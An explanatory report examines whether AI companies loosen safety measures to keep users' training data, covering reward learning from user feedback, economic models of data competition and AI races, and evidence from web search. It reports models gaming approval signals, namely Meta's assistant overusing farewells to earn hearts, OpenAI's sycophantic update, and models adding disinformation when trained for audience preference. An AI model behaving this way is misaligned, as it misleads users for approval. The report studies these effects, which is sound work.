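# Do AI developers relax safety measures to protect their flow of user data?

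## How usage becomes training data, and where safety measures interrupt it

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product yields data, the company improves the product with that data, and the better product attracts more use. Search engines and music services ran such loops years before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022. AI companies can run one too, by training their next model on people's conversations with the current one. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, and Meta with its assistant, Meta AI.

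The same companies limit what people can do with their products by having their models refuse some requests, closing accounts, setting minimum ages and checking conversations for signs of misuse. Some users leave over these limits. A company that trains on its users' conversations then loses their data as well as their money, which gives it another reason to keep its limits loose. It is much harder to establish whether this has ever led a company to relax a safety measure, and the answer depends on how conversations become training data.

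### From one conversation to the next model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses for the next word are close to random, and later they settle on "right", "around" or "back". The second phase, post-training, turns this predictor into a safer and more usable assistant.

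Part of post-training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the developer rates them, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Each rating is a reward signal, and developers usually combine several, such as one for correctness, one for safety and one for how much users like the response.

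Suppose a tenant on a free plan asks a chatbot to write a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The company logs the request and the answer, and the tenant's settings determine whether it may train on them. Most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026), so a tenant who has never opened the settings is probably contributing training data. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response may release that entire conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

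The next step is filtering. OpenAI says it filters the training data for its GPT-5.6 models to reduce personal information and uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to screen out harmful material.

The remaining text alone does not show whether the letter was any good. To learn that, the company needs user signals, which indicate what a user liked. The tenant might click thumbs-up, choose between two drafts, keep the letter with few edits or come back the next day. Explicit clicks are scarce, and poor design may be part of the reason. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on their AI features. Common faults included feedback tools that were hard to find and wording that was hard to understand.

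*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what can happen next, using the hearts that users of Meta AI can attach to responses. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team at Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, though contented users may simply do both. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with a heart, and used them to train a reward model, a smaller language model that estimates how likely a response is to earn a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

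Meta then trained three versions of one model. In each, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team compared them in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Since about 0.1% of responses received a heart before the increase, the larger gain comes to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses.

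Along with this gain, Meta's internal helpfulness score fell by 4% in the milder version and by 16% in the stronger one, and the safety score fell in both. The stronger version also overused the word "bye", which appeared in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, apparently because users often give hearts to farewells and the model had learned the pattern.

Before deciding whether to release a candidate model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks, has its own experts try the model, and tests it on a small number of users. These checks do not catch every problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI collects new conversations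 from whichever version it releases, and the cycle repeats.

### Across-user and within-user learning

*Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) distinguishes two ways companies can learn from usage. In across-user learning, which economists also call a data network effect, data from some users improves the product for everyone. Meta's hearts are an example, since a small number of taps changed the assistant's tone for everyone who received the new version. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person who supplied the data. If the chatbot remembers the landlord's name and the boiler's history, the tenant has less to type for the next letter, but other tenants don't benefit.

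Memory of this kind makes it harder to leave, because the tenant would have to explain everything again to a competitor. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls it the most potent form of lock-in so far, but supports the claim with argument, not measurement. A user with a year of stored history may put up with an occasional refusal, which leaves the company freer to be stricter about safety. But the prospect of keeping users for years also makes it more important to win them early, and strictness could put them off. The flywheel argument rests mainly on across-user learning, where each user who leaves means a little less data to improve the product for everyone else.

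### Consumer and business data

OpenAI and Anthropic can train on conversations from consumer plans, free or paid, subject to each user's settings. By default they do not train on business traffic, which includes company subscriptions and the API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* and the edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial customers both set out this default. Both companies make an exception for customers who choose to share data. A business's usage can still produce within-user learning. Hagiu gives the example of a customised model that improves as a firm's employees use it, while none of the learning reaches the general model.

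It is unclear how much consumer conversations contribute to training, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses what share of its data came from users. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, names ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex as sources of user data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from people who allow it or who send feedback. Both companies also trained on web pages, third-party data and synthetic data, which is generated by AI models. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Each model's text data came to more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even a small share from users could matter, since web crawls can't supply a record of what users liked.

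### What safety measures do to the loop

Suppose the tenant asks how to force the lock on the landlord's boiler room. The model may refuse, meaning it declines all or part of the request. The company loses a user if the tenant then switches to a competitor. Even if the tenant stays, the log contains no successful answer for them to approve of, though the request itself could help train a misuse detector. Some refusals are mistakes, called over-refusals. This would be one if the landlord had asked the tenant to open the door, because the request would then be harmless. Correcting over-refusals would please users and bring in data with little or no loss of safety, so a fall in refusals does not by itself show that a company has become less careful.

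Refusals also affect the reward signal, because users rarely give a heart to a response that turns them down. Han and colleagues observed that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering such examples out of the data helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That reward had the same weight in all three versions, but the safety score still fell once hearts counted towards the reward. User signals can therefore erode safety even if no users leave and nobody at the company decides to relax a rule.

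Age limits and account bans act earlier in the loop by keeping people off the service, so the company never logs the conversations they would have had. A company can also keep a user without training on their conversations. OpenAI, for example, lets parents who link their account to a teenager's decide whether it may train on the teenager's conversations.

Monitoring, the automated or human checking of conversations for misuse or danger, usually needs stored conversations, so it favours longer retention, the time for which a company keeps prompts and outputs. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, although it does not train on such chats. By contrast, the consumer edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to train models for its safeguards team on conversations flagged for safety review, whether or not the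 user agreed to training in general. For consumer conversations, a safety team and a team that wants more data may well ask for the same storage policy.

Business customers with secrets to protect often don't want the provider to store their data. OpenAI offers qualifying organisations zero data retention (ZDR), a contract under which it does not store their prompts and outputs. A provider that has agreed to this cannot search old conversations for a pattern of misuse. If it insists on storage, it may lose the customer. It would then lose mostly revenue rather than training data, because by default it does not train on business customers' data.

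### The argument and its rival

The claim that companies relax safety to protect their data has four links:

1. Usage data improves models.
2. The improvement wins users.
3. Safety measures lose users or data.
4. Developers respond by relaxing those measures.

Any of them can fail. Usage data may be replaceable. Hagiu considers naturally strong data loops rare because they require usage that reveals clear preferences and learning that runs automatically. Hagiu also notes that competitors can often buy data, use public collections or build better algorithms. In Meta's experiment, user data increased the number of hearts, but the score based on expert judgements of helpfulness went down.

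A better model also does not necessarily attract users. Meta reported how many hearts each version received in the A/B test, but not whether more people came back. If improvements are gradual and hard to see, users may not notice them enough to switch.

It is also uncertain how many users safety measures drive away. Many users never meet a refusal that matters to them, and some customers, such as parents and corporate buyers, have reasons to prefer a cautious product. Even a developer that does lose users can keep its safety margin, the caution beyond what would maximise its short-term usage or revenue. It can try to reduce over-refusals first, or accept the loss, and its choice will depend partly on how much a user's data is worth to it.

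Revenue is a simpler explanation for any relaxation that does occur. Consumers pay for subscriptions, businesses pay for API traffic, and ChatGPT carries advertising. A company that had never trained on user conversations would still have the same incentive to loosen a rule that drove users away. Protecting revenue and protecting the supply of training data would usually lead a company to behave the same way.

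The data motive and the revenue motive are easier to distinguish when data and money come from different people. Business customers on default terms bring revenue but no training data, so leniency towards them suggests a revenue motive. Leniency towards free users who allow training fits the data motive better, because they provide data without paying for a subscription, although they may see advertisements and some will subscribe later. Stronger evidence of a data motive would be a company giving up revenue to obtain data, or internal documents naming data as the reason for relaxing a safety measure.

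## Economic models of data, competition and safety spending

### What a lost user costs

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the value of users' data can change a decision about safety.

Let *r* be the strictness of a chatbot's filter against dangerous requests, and *N*(*r*) the number of users the company keeps at that strictness. Each user brings a yearly margin *m*, which is revenue minus the cost of serving them, and data worth *v* a year. The company also expects to pay *H*(*r*) for harm its chatbot causes, through lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation. Its yearly profit is then:

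profit = (*m* + *v*) × *N*(*r*) − *H*(*r*)

Suppose the company has 100 million users, and a stricter filter would drive away 0.5% of them, or 500,000 people. If *m* is $20, the company loses $10 million a year in margin. If it has no use for the data, it should install the filter whenever that prevents more than $10 million of harm. If it trains on the data and *v* is $10, it loses another $5 million, so the filter must prevent more than $15 million of harm to be worth installing. In this example, a filter that prevents $12 million of harm is no longer worth installing once the company trains on user data.

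The company's choice depends only on the sum of *m* and *v*, so a company with a margin of $30 and no interest in data would make the same choice. The value *v* has to be net of the cost of using the data. Hagiu points out that companies keep paying to gather, clean, secure and process data for as long as they learn from it.

So far each user's data has been worth the same amount, but returns probably diminish: the millionth conversation about broken boilers improves a model less than the hundredth. One way to represent this is to value all of a company's data at *k* × ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* sets the scale. Each doubling of the number of users then adds the same amount. Losing 0.5% of users costs about 0.005*k* at any size, while the lost margin still grows with the number of users. With *k* at $1 billion and *m* at $20, the costs are:

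| Users | Margin lost | Data value lost | Data's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1 million | $5 million | 83% |
| 100 million | $10 million | $5 million | 33% |
| 1 billion | $100 million | $5 million | 5% |

By this reasoning, a wish for data is most likely to affect safety decisions at smaller companies. But the result depends on *k* being the same for all three. A better model is worth more to a company with more customers, and if *k* grows in proportion to the number of users, data's share of the cost no longer falls as companies get larger. How quickly returns diminish has to be measured, and the best measurements come from web search.

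### Why a company that wants data might still be strict

Strict safety measures can attract users as well as drive them away. If the filter in the example also persuaded 200,000 cautious parents to sign up, the net loss would be 300,000 users, and the company would install the filter if it prevented more than $9 million in harm. With enough new users, the company would install it even if it prevented no harm.

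Data can be a reason for caution, because a scandal may lead people to opt out of training. At $10 a user, the data in the example is worth $1 billion a year. If a scandal led a tenth of the people who allow training to opt out, the company would lose about $100 million worth of data. A filter that lowered the yearly chance of such a scandal by five percentage points would save an expected $5 million worth of data, the same amount the company loses from the users the filter drives away.

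Liability matters because *H* includes only the harm the company pays for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on other people or is hard to trace. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm. Suppose the filter prevents $40 million of harm. If the company pays for 30% of that harm, the filter saves it $12 million, which is less than the filter's $15 million cost. If courts raised the company's share to 40%, the saving would be $16 million and the company would install the filter.

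### When a data lead lasts

The value of a user's data also depends on how it affects the company's competitive position. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an incumbent and an entrant that compete over infinitely many periods. In each period, all customers buy from whichever company offers the better value after price. Each product has a standalone value plus the value added by what the company has learned from past sales. This added value grows with each period of sales until it reaches a ceiling.

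Since winning customers now improves the product later, a company may sell below cost. The most it will sacrifice is the difference between the future profit it expects if it wins the current period and the profit it expects if it loses. Hagiu and Wright found that one cutoff, Δ, decides the outcome. If the entrant's standalone advantage is at least Δ, it wins now and in every later period; otherwise the incumbent always wins. The cutoff can be written as:

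Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δʲ × [*I*(*j*) − *E*(*j*)], summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *I*(*j*) and *E*(*j*) are the learned values of the incumbent's and the entrant's products after *j* more periods of sales. The weight the companies give next period's profit relative to this period's is δ, which is between 0 and 1. In effect, Δ is the incumbent's average future learning lead, weighted toward nearer periods.

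Suppose each period of sales adds one unit of value, up to a ceiling of ten, and the incumbent has reached the ceiling while the entrant starts from zero. With δ at 0.9, Δ is about 4.1. An entrant with a standalone advantage of five would win, even though its product is five units worse today, because it would be willing to sell at a low price while it caught up. With δ at 0.99, Δ falls to about 0.5, so patient companies with the same capacity to learn are nearly equal competitors, however much data one of them has at the start.

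This changes if neither company can charge customers or pay them. Hagiu and Wright showed that customers would then choose whichever product is better today, since no subsidy would compensate them for waiting. In the example, the entrant would need a standalone advantage of ten. A data lead can therefore be much harder to overcome when products are free.

An entrant can also win by learning faster, or by continuing to learn after the incumbent has stopped. Hagiu and Wright examined a case in which more data brings no improvement at first, then steady improvement up to a limit. If a technical advance reduces the data both companies need before they start improving, the incumbent benefits more, because it reaches that point first. Once both are improving, an advance that lets them reach the limit sooner helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead.

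The cutoff is the same whether companies learn across users or within users. Some products, such as chatbots with memory, may learn in both ways. A customer builds up a personal history with one product and also wants it to improve from everyone else's use. Each customer therefore has reason to join the product they expect others to join, even if all the products are free. If people expect others to stay with the incumbent, it can keep its lead over a better competitor. However, Hagiu and Wright judge in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock users in less.

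Hagiu and Wright did not model safety, but their account of subsidies suggests how it might enter. A company with a free chatbot cannot cut its price to win users, but it could loosen the chatbot's restrictions, giving up some safety to gain data as other companies give up money. Part of the benefit is keeping that data from a competitor, so even a company with little left to learn has some reason to hold on to its users. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a company that is too far behind offers no subsidy, because winning one more period would not put it on course to win later ones. By the same logic, a company that far behind would have no reason to relax its rules to gain data.

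### Free platforms and data that loses value

Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel (2026), in *When does quality beat data?*, start with a model in which products are free. An incumbent with a stock of data, *D*, competes with an entrant that has no data but whose basic quality is higher by *q*. Users choose a platform each period and can switch freely. They differ in taste, and θ measures how strongly they prefer the platform closer to their taste. Data keeps a fraction γ of its value from one period to the next, and β measures how much users benefit from each unit of data.

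In the main case, where *D* is neither very small nor very large, the outcome depends on whether β is above or below a threshold:

threshold = *q*/*D* + θ × (1 − γ)

The entrant gains users in every period if β is below the threshold, and the incumbent does if β is above it. To illustrate their model, Halaburda and colleagues set *q* at 0.1, *D* at 0.5, θ at 1 and γ at 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.7. If β is 0.65, their equations give the incumbent 59% of users in the first period after entry, then 56%, 51% and 44%, and the entrant eventually takes the whole market. A company may therefore be on course to lose its users while it still has most of them. If β is 0.75, the incumbent's share rises from 68% to 75% and then to 90%.

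The entrant does better when its quality advantage is larger, when the incumbent starts with less data, or when data ages faster. Stronger differences in taste also help the entrant. At the threshold, the incumbent has more than half the users, so the undecided user has tastes closer to the entrant's and joins the entrant if tastes matter more.

Making data more valuable helps the incumbent in this model. Halaburda and colleagues contrast this with the 2023 published version of Hagiu and Wright's paper, where making new data more valuable helps the entrant catch up. They attribute the difference to users' varied tastes, which allow both platforms to keep some users. A higher β also raises the value of the data the incumbent already has, which may be another part of the explanation. In Hagiu and Wright's 2020 version, raising the value of old and new data together likewise favours an incumbent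 that is further along the same learning curve.

This model does not include safety either, but Halaburda and colleagues extend it to let platforms sell personal data, which users dislike. A platform on course to dominate can sell some data and still win, but the amount it can sell without losing shrinks to zero as β approaches the threshold. A filter that annoys users would reduce a platform's appeal in much the same way. By analogy, a company with a secure lead could keep a wide safety margin and still win, but in a close contest even a small margin might lose it the market.

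They also considered a rule that would force both platforms to share all their data continuously. Market shares would then depend only on quality and taste. If a user left because of a refusal, the company would still receive that user's later conversations from the competitor. It would lose revenue but no data, so *v* in the earlier calculation would drop to zero. Halaburda and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would create privacy and intellectual property problems. Hagiu and Wright add that an entrant expecting to receive the incumbent's data may compete less hard for customers, which can leave them worse off.

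### Racing when disaster harms everyone

In these models of data, the worst outcome for a company is losing the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner might cause a disaster that harms every competitor. In this race, *n* teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

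A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is successful, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

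(*s* × *e*)/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, they choose full safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more than the advantage a team can gain by reducing safety.

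More information usually raises the risk of disaster. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows, and with the same numbers the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67%. Extra teams help in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

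Later models add conditions under which companies might slow down. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two companies that share a risk of disaster can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace.

A data flywheel would probably make such a race more dangerous by increasing *e*. If the company that falls behind also loses the data it needs to catch up, a competitor's success harms it more. The connection to safety rules for consumers is looser, because Armstrong and colleagues modelled one decisive race to build a transformative AI, whereas a chatbot company can lose users this month and win them back the next. The commercial equivalent resembles a choice described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,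 in which a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

Experiments with people support the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The rules of the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out, may partly explain this. Unsafe choices always give a higher payoff in the current round. They also raise the chance that the winner loses everything, but a player who finishes behind never faces that risk. A player who expects to lose therefore risks nothing by choosing unsafe development, unlike a real company, which can still face lawsuits if it finishes second.

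### When safety wins customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about competition. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. It lowers the firms' costs, but its mistakes, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, lead to fines or hurt the firms' reputations. The developer and the firms can each pay for more safety training.

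The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms add their own safety training and finally decide how much to sell. The cost of accidents falls as safety data increases, quickly at first and then more slowly.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand its sales, partly by taking them from competitors. These captured sales cancel out across the industry, but each firm still has a reason to pursue them. Tsoy found that competing firms therefore invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise joint profit. For five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and whose accident costs halve each time the safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas put each firm's target for safety data about 53% above the coordinated level.

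This result compares competing firms with coordinated ones, and it does not mean that every additional competitor improves safety. More competitors leave each firm with less profit and so less reason to invest. In the same example, the target is about 17% lower with five firms than with two. The developer may also invest too little, because its work benefits every firm but its fees capture only part of that benefit.

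Tsoy disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues mainly because they make opposite assumptions about how safety affects a competitor's position. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, every bit of caution lowers a team's score. In Tsoy's market, safety training never makes the language model less useful, so a safer firm sells more. A disaster in the race is equally bad for all the teams, whereas in Tsoy's market the firm where an accident occurs loses money. The race has a single winner, while Tsoy assumes the technology does not let any firm drive the others out. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

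The safety measure determines which assumptions are more realistic. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that does not give bad legal advice, so Tsoy's model fits that case well. But a user who is refused help with picking a lock may leave, and the lock's owner may not be a customer. The data motive applies mostly to cases like this, because it concerns consumers rather than business customers.

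In an extension of Tsoy's model with several developers, competition lowers their fees but does not change safety investment, provided that switching remains costly. Tsoy also finds that shifting existing liability for accidents between the developer and the firms changes only the fees, because the developer passes its share on. Adding new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't prevent most of them, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest.

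### Training a model to win an audience

All of these economic models assume that someone chooses a level of safety, whereas in Meta's experiment with hearts, safety fell as a by-product of training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a similar effect in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The language models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

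The audience was 20 invented characters played by another AI model, GPT-4o-mini. For each item, the characters read two competing texts, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the language model to produce texts like the one most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the language model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

Training made the texts slightly more persuasive. In simulated head-to-head contests with the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie, the version trained on comments won about 56% of the time for Llama's sales pitches and 57.5% for Qwen's social media posts. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the simulated gain carried over to real readers for at least that task.

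To measure deception, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each text with its source. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% (from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts). In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. The share of Qwen's campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2%. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. These changes occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

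Other results were weaker. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches that El and Zou report for Llama was from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches per thousand. Their repeated measurements of the untrained version ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the rise could be noise. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The trained versions again won more often, and misleading pitches and populist rhetoric increased. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

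The simulated customers never received the products, so they could not discover that the watch case was not silicone, return it or warn anyone else. Deception therefore brought no later penalty, and in the terms of the earlier calculation, *H* was zero. El and Zou accept that real users might use what they know to penalise fabrications, which would weaken the effect. The result applies most directly to training on immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, given before users have had time to find out whether an answer was true.

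El and Zou also came across a safety rule that OpenAI had kept despite its commercial cost. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, the system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

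## Web search: the best-measured data advantage

Search engines have learned from clicks for decades, so researchers can measure how much extra data improves a product and how many users the improvement attracts. These are the first two steps in the argument that companies relax safety to protect their data. A US antitrust case against Google also revealed how the largest search engine uses its user data.

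### How a click improves ranking

If many people search for "boiler pressure keeps dropping", skip the first two results and click on the third, the search engine can move the third result up for the next person. It can also record how quickly people come back from a page, since a quick return suggests that the page didn't help.

In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia described how Google does this. One of its core ranking systems, Navboost, is essentially a giant table of queries and clicks from the previous 13 months. Google also uses these records to decide which web pages to visit and how often to check them for changes. A newer system, RankEmbed, is a deep-learning model that can find suitable pages even when the query leaves out some of the relevant words. Google trains it on search logs and human raters' scores. It needs a hundredth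 of the data that earlier ranking models used and gives better results.

A table of clicks helps only with queries that people have made before. Thousands of people may ask about falling boiler pressure, but perhaps nobody has yet searched for a certain error code on a certain boiler model. According to a Google document, these rare or "long-tail" queries made up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries.

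Google's lead in data is largest in web search. Americans enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its competitors combined. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect the 13 months of data that Google's Navboost system uses. An expert witness analysed 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing over seven days, and found that 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing.

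### Whether more data gives better results

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines changed how long they stored past searches, after pressure from policymakers. According to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, Bing cut its storage period from 18 months to 6, and Yahoo cut its period from 13 months to 3 but later raised it to 18. These changes did not affect traffic from the search engines to other websites, and Chiou and Tucker concluded that there was little evidence of any loss of accuracy.

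Shorter storage protects users' privacy and takes data away from the company, so this is the closest that research on search comes to testing how much a protective measure hurts the company. The harm seems to have been very small. But the search engines kept their most recent records, which are probably the most useful, and total traffic is a coarse measure that could stay level while results for rare queries got worse.

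In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) studied rare queries directly. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that closed soon afterwards. Cliqz sorted a week of German queries from April 2020 into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group. Queries in the rarest group averaged one search a week.

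Cliqz then answered the same queries with the same algorithm, reducing the share of its click data it used from 100% to 0.1%. More than 560 online workers and two research assistants rated a selection of these results, along with results from Google and Bing, on a seven-point scale. The raters did not know which search engine had produced each result.

For the three more popular groups of queries, Cliqz's ratings stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, Cliqz's ratings were lower and still rising when it used all its data, while Google's results were only slightly worse than for popular queries. These two rare groups made up 74% of searches, so they largely determined which search engine was better overall.

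Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because a search engine with less data would also have a less well-trained algorithm. But their rounding method may have inflated the estimates. To simulate having less data, they scaled down the number of clicks on each result and rounded down to a whole number, so a result with a single click dropped to zero at the first reduction. Rare queries have many such results. The experiment also only removed data, so it can't show how good Cliqz would have become with Google's data, and the researchers leave open whether it could have matched Google.

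They also describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen with a smaller search engine in China, which drew partly on the market leader's data to suggest queries as people typed. When it lost this access, the click rate on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. The leader's suggestions reflect its algorithm as well as its data, so the data alone may account for only part of the drop.

### Whether better results win users

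In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured both links for Google and Bing on desktop computers in the US. They first used Bing's logs to estimate how the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, rose as queries new to Bing accumulated searches.

The relationship was close to logarithmic, as the earlier calculation assumed for the value of data. By their formula, going from 10 searches to 100 raises a query's click-through rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2.0, so 90 more searches help a rare query nearly as much as 9,000 more help a common one.

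They estimated that Google's data would lift Bing's overall click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches. The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of losing a few users. If Bing lost 0.5% of its searches, the same share as in the earlier example of a strict filter, its click-through rate would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points, or fewer than five clicks per 100,000 searches.

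Allcott and colleagues studied how users respond to search quality by recruiting 2,354 people and recording their searches through a browser extension. They offered some Google users money to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so the least relevant ones came first. These participants rated Bing lower than the others did, but few of them seem to have left because of the worse results. The estimated drop in Bing's market share was 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

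Experience with Bing made a bigger difference. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% picked Bing. When they offered $10 for two weeks of using Bing, 58% switched, and a third of them chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

The team then simulated what would happen if Google had to share its click data with Bing. Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. Bing's results would improve only a little, and most Google users would never find out about the improvement. The team also simulated a market in which users were attentive, knew how good both products were and could switch at no cost. Google's share in that market was 75.7% without data sharing and 75.6% with it.

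Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. They estimated the value of data from new queries only, and their model leaves out any response by Google. Data sharing had a larger effect when they assumed the strongest reaction to quality that their experiment allows, but the effect was still small compared with that of ending users' inattention and misperceptions.

These results are compatible with the findings from Cliqz. Bing already had far more data than Cliqz, so it had less to gain, and Klein and colleagues measured the quality of results without testing whether anyone would switch. Google's data might help it more on phones than on desktop computers, because Bing handles only 1.3% of mobile searches in the US, as the District Court noted.

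The first link of the flywheel argument therefore holds in search, mainly for rare queries and small companies. The second link is weak, at least on desktop computers. A search engine that lost a few users to a safety measure would have little reason to worry about losing their data, and more reason to worry about losing advertising revenue.

### What the court found and ordered

The District Court considered data more important than these estimates suggest. In 2024 it ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. About half of all US queries went through the defaults these contracts covered. In its September 2025 opinion on remedies, the court described "a dazzling flywheel of queries and quality" for Google and the opposite for its competitors, which saw too few rare, local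 and recent queries to answer them well. That made it harder for them to attract the users who would have supplied more.

This conclusion rests on Google's internal documents and on testimony, some of it from competitors that stood to receive the data. The court did not calculate how much of Google's lead came from the illegal contracts, and held that the law did not require it to. The court knew of an earlier version of the study by Allcott and colleagues, which estimated that data sharing would shift market share by roughly 1%. It accepted that a large competitor such as Bing might gain little on desktop computers, but expected smaller search engines to gain more.

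The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. It ordered Google to share some data with "qualified competitors", which must meet security standards and show that they plan to compete in search. Google must give them a one-time copy of information about the pages in its index. It must also share the click records behind Navboost and the click data used to train RankEmbed at least twice, up to a limit that the court left to be set later. Google can keep its ranking models, its advertising data and its database of facts about people, places and things.

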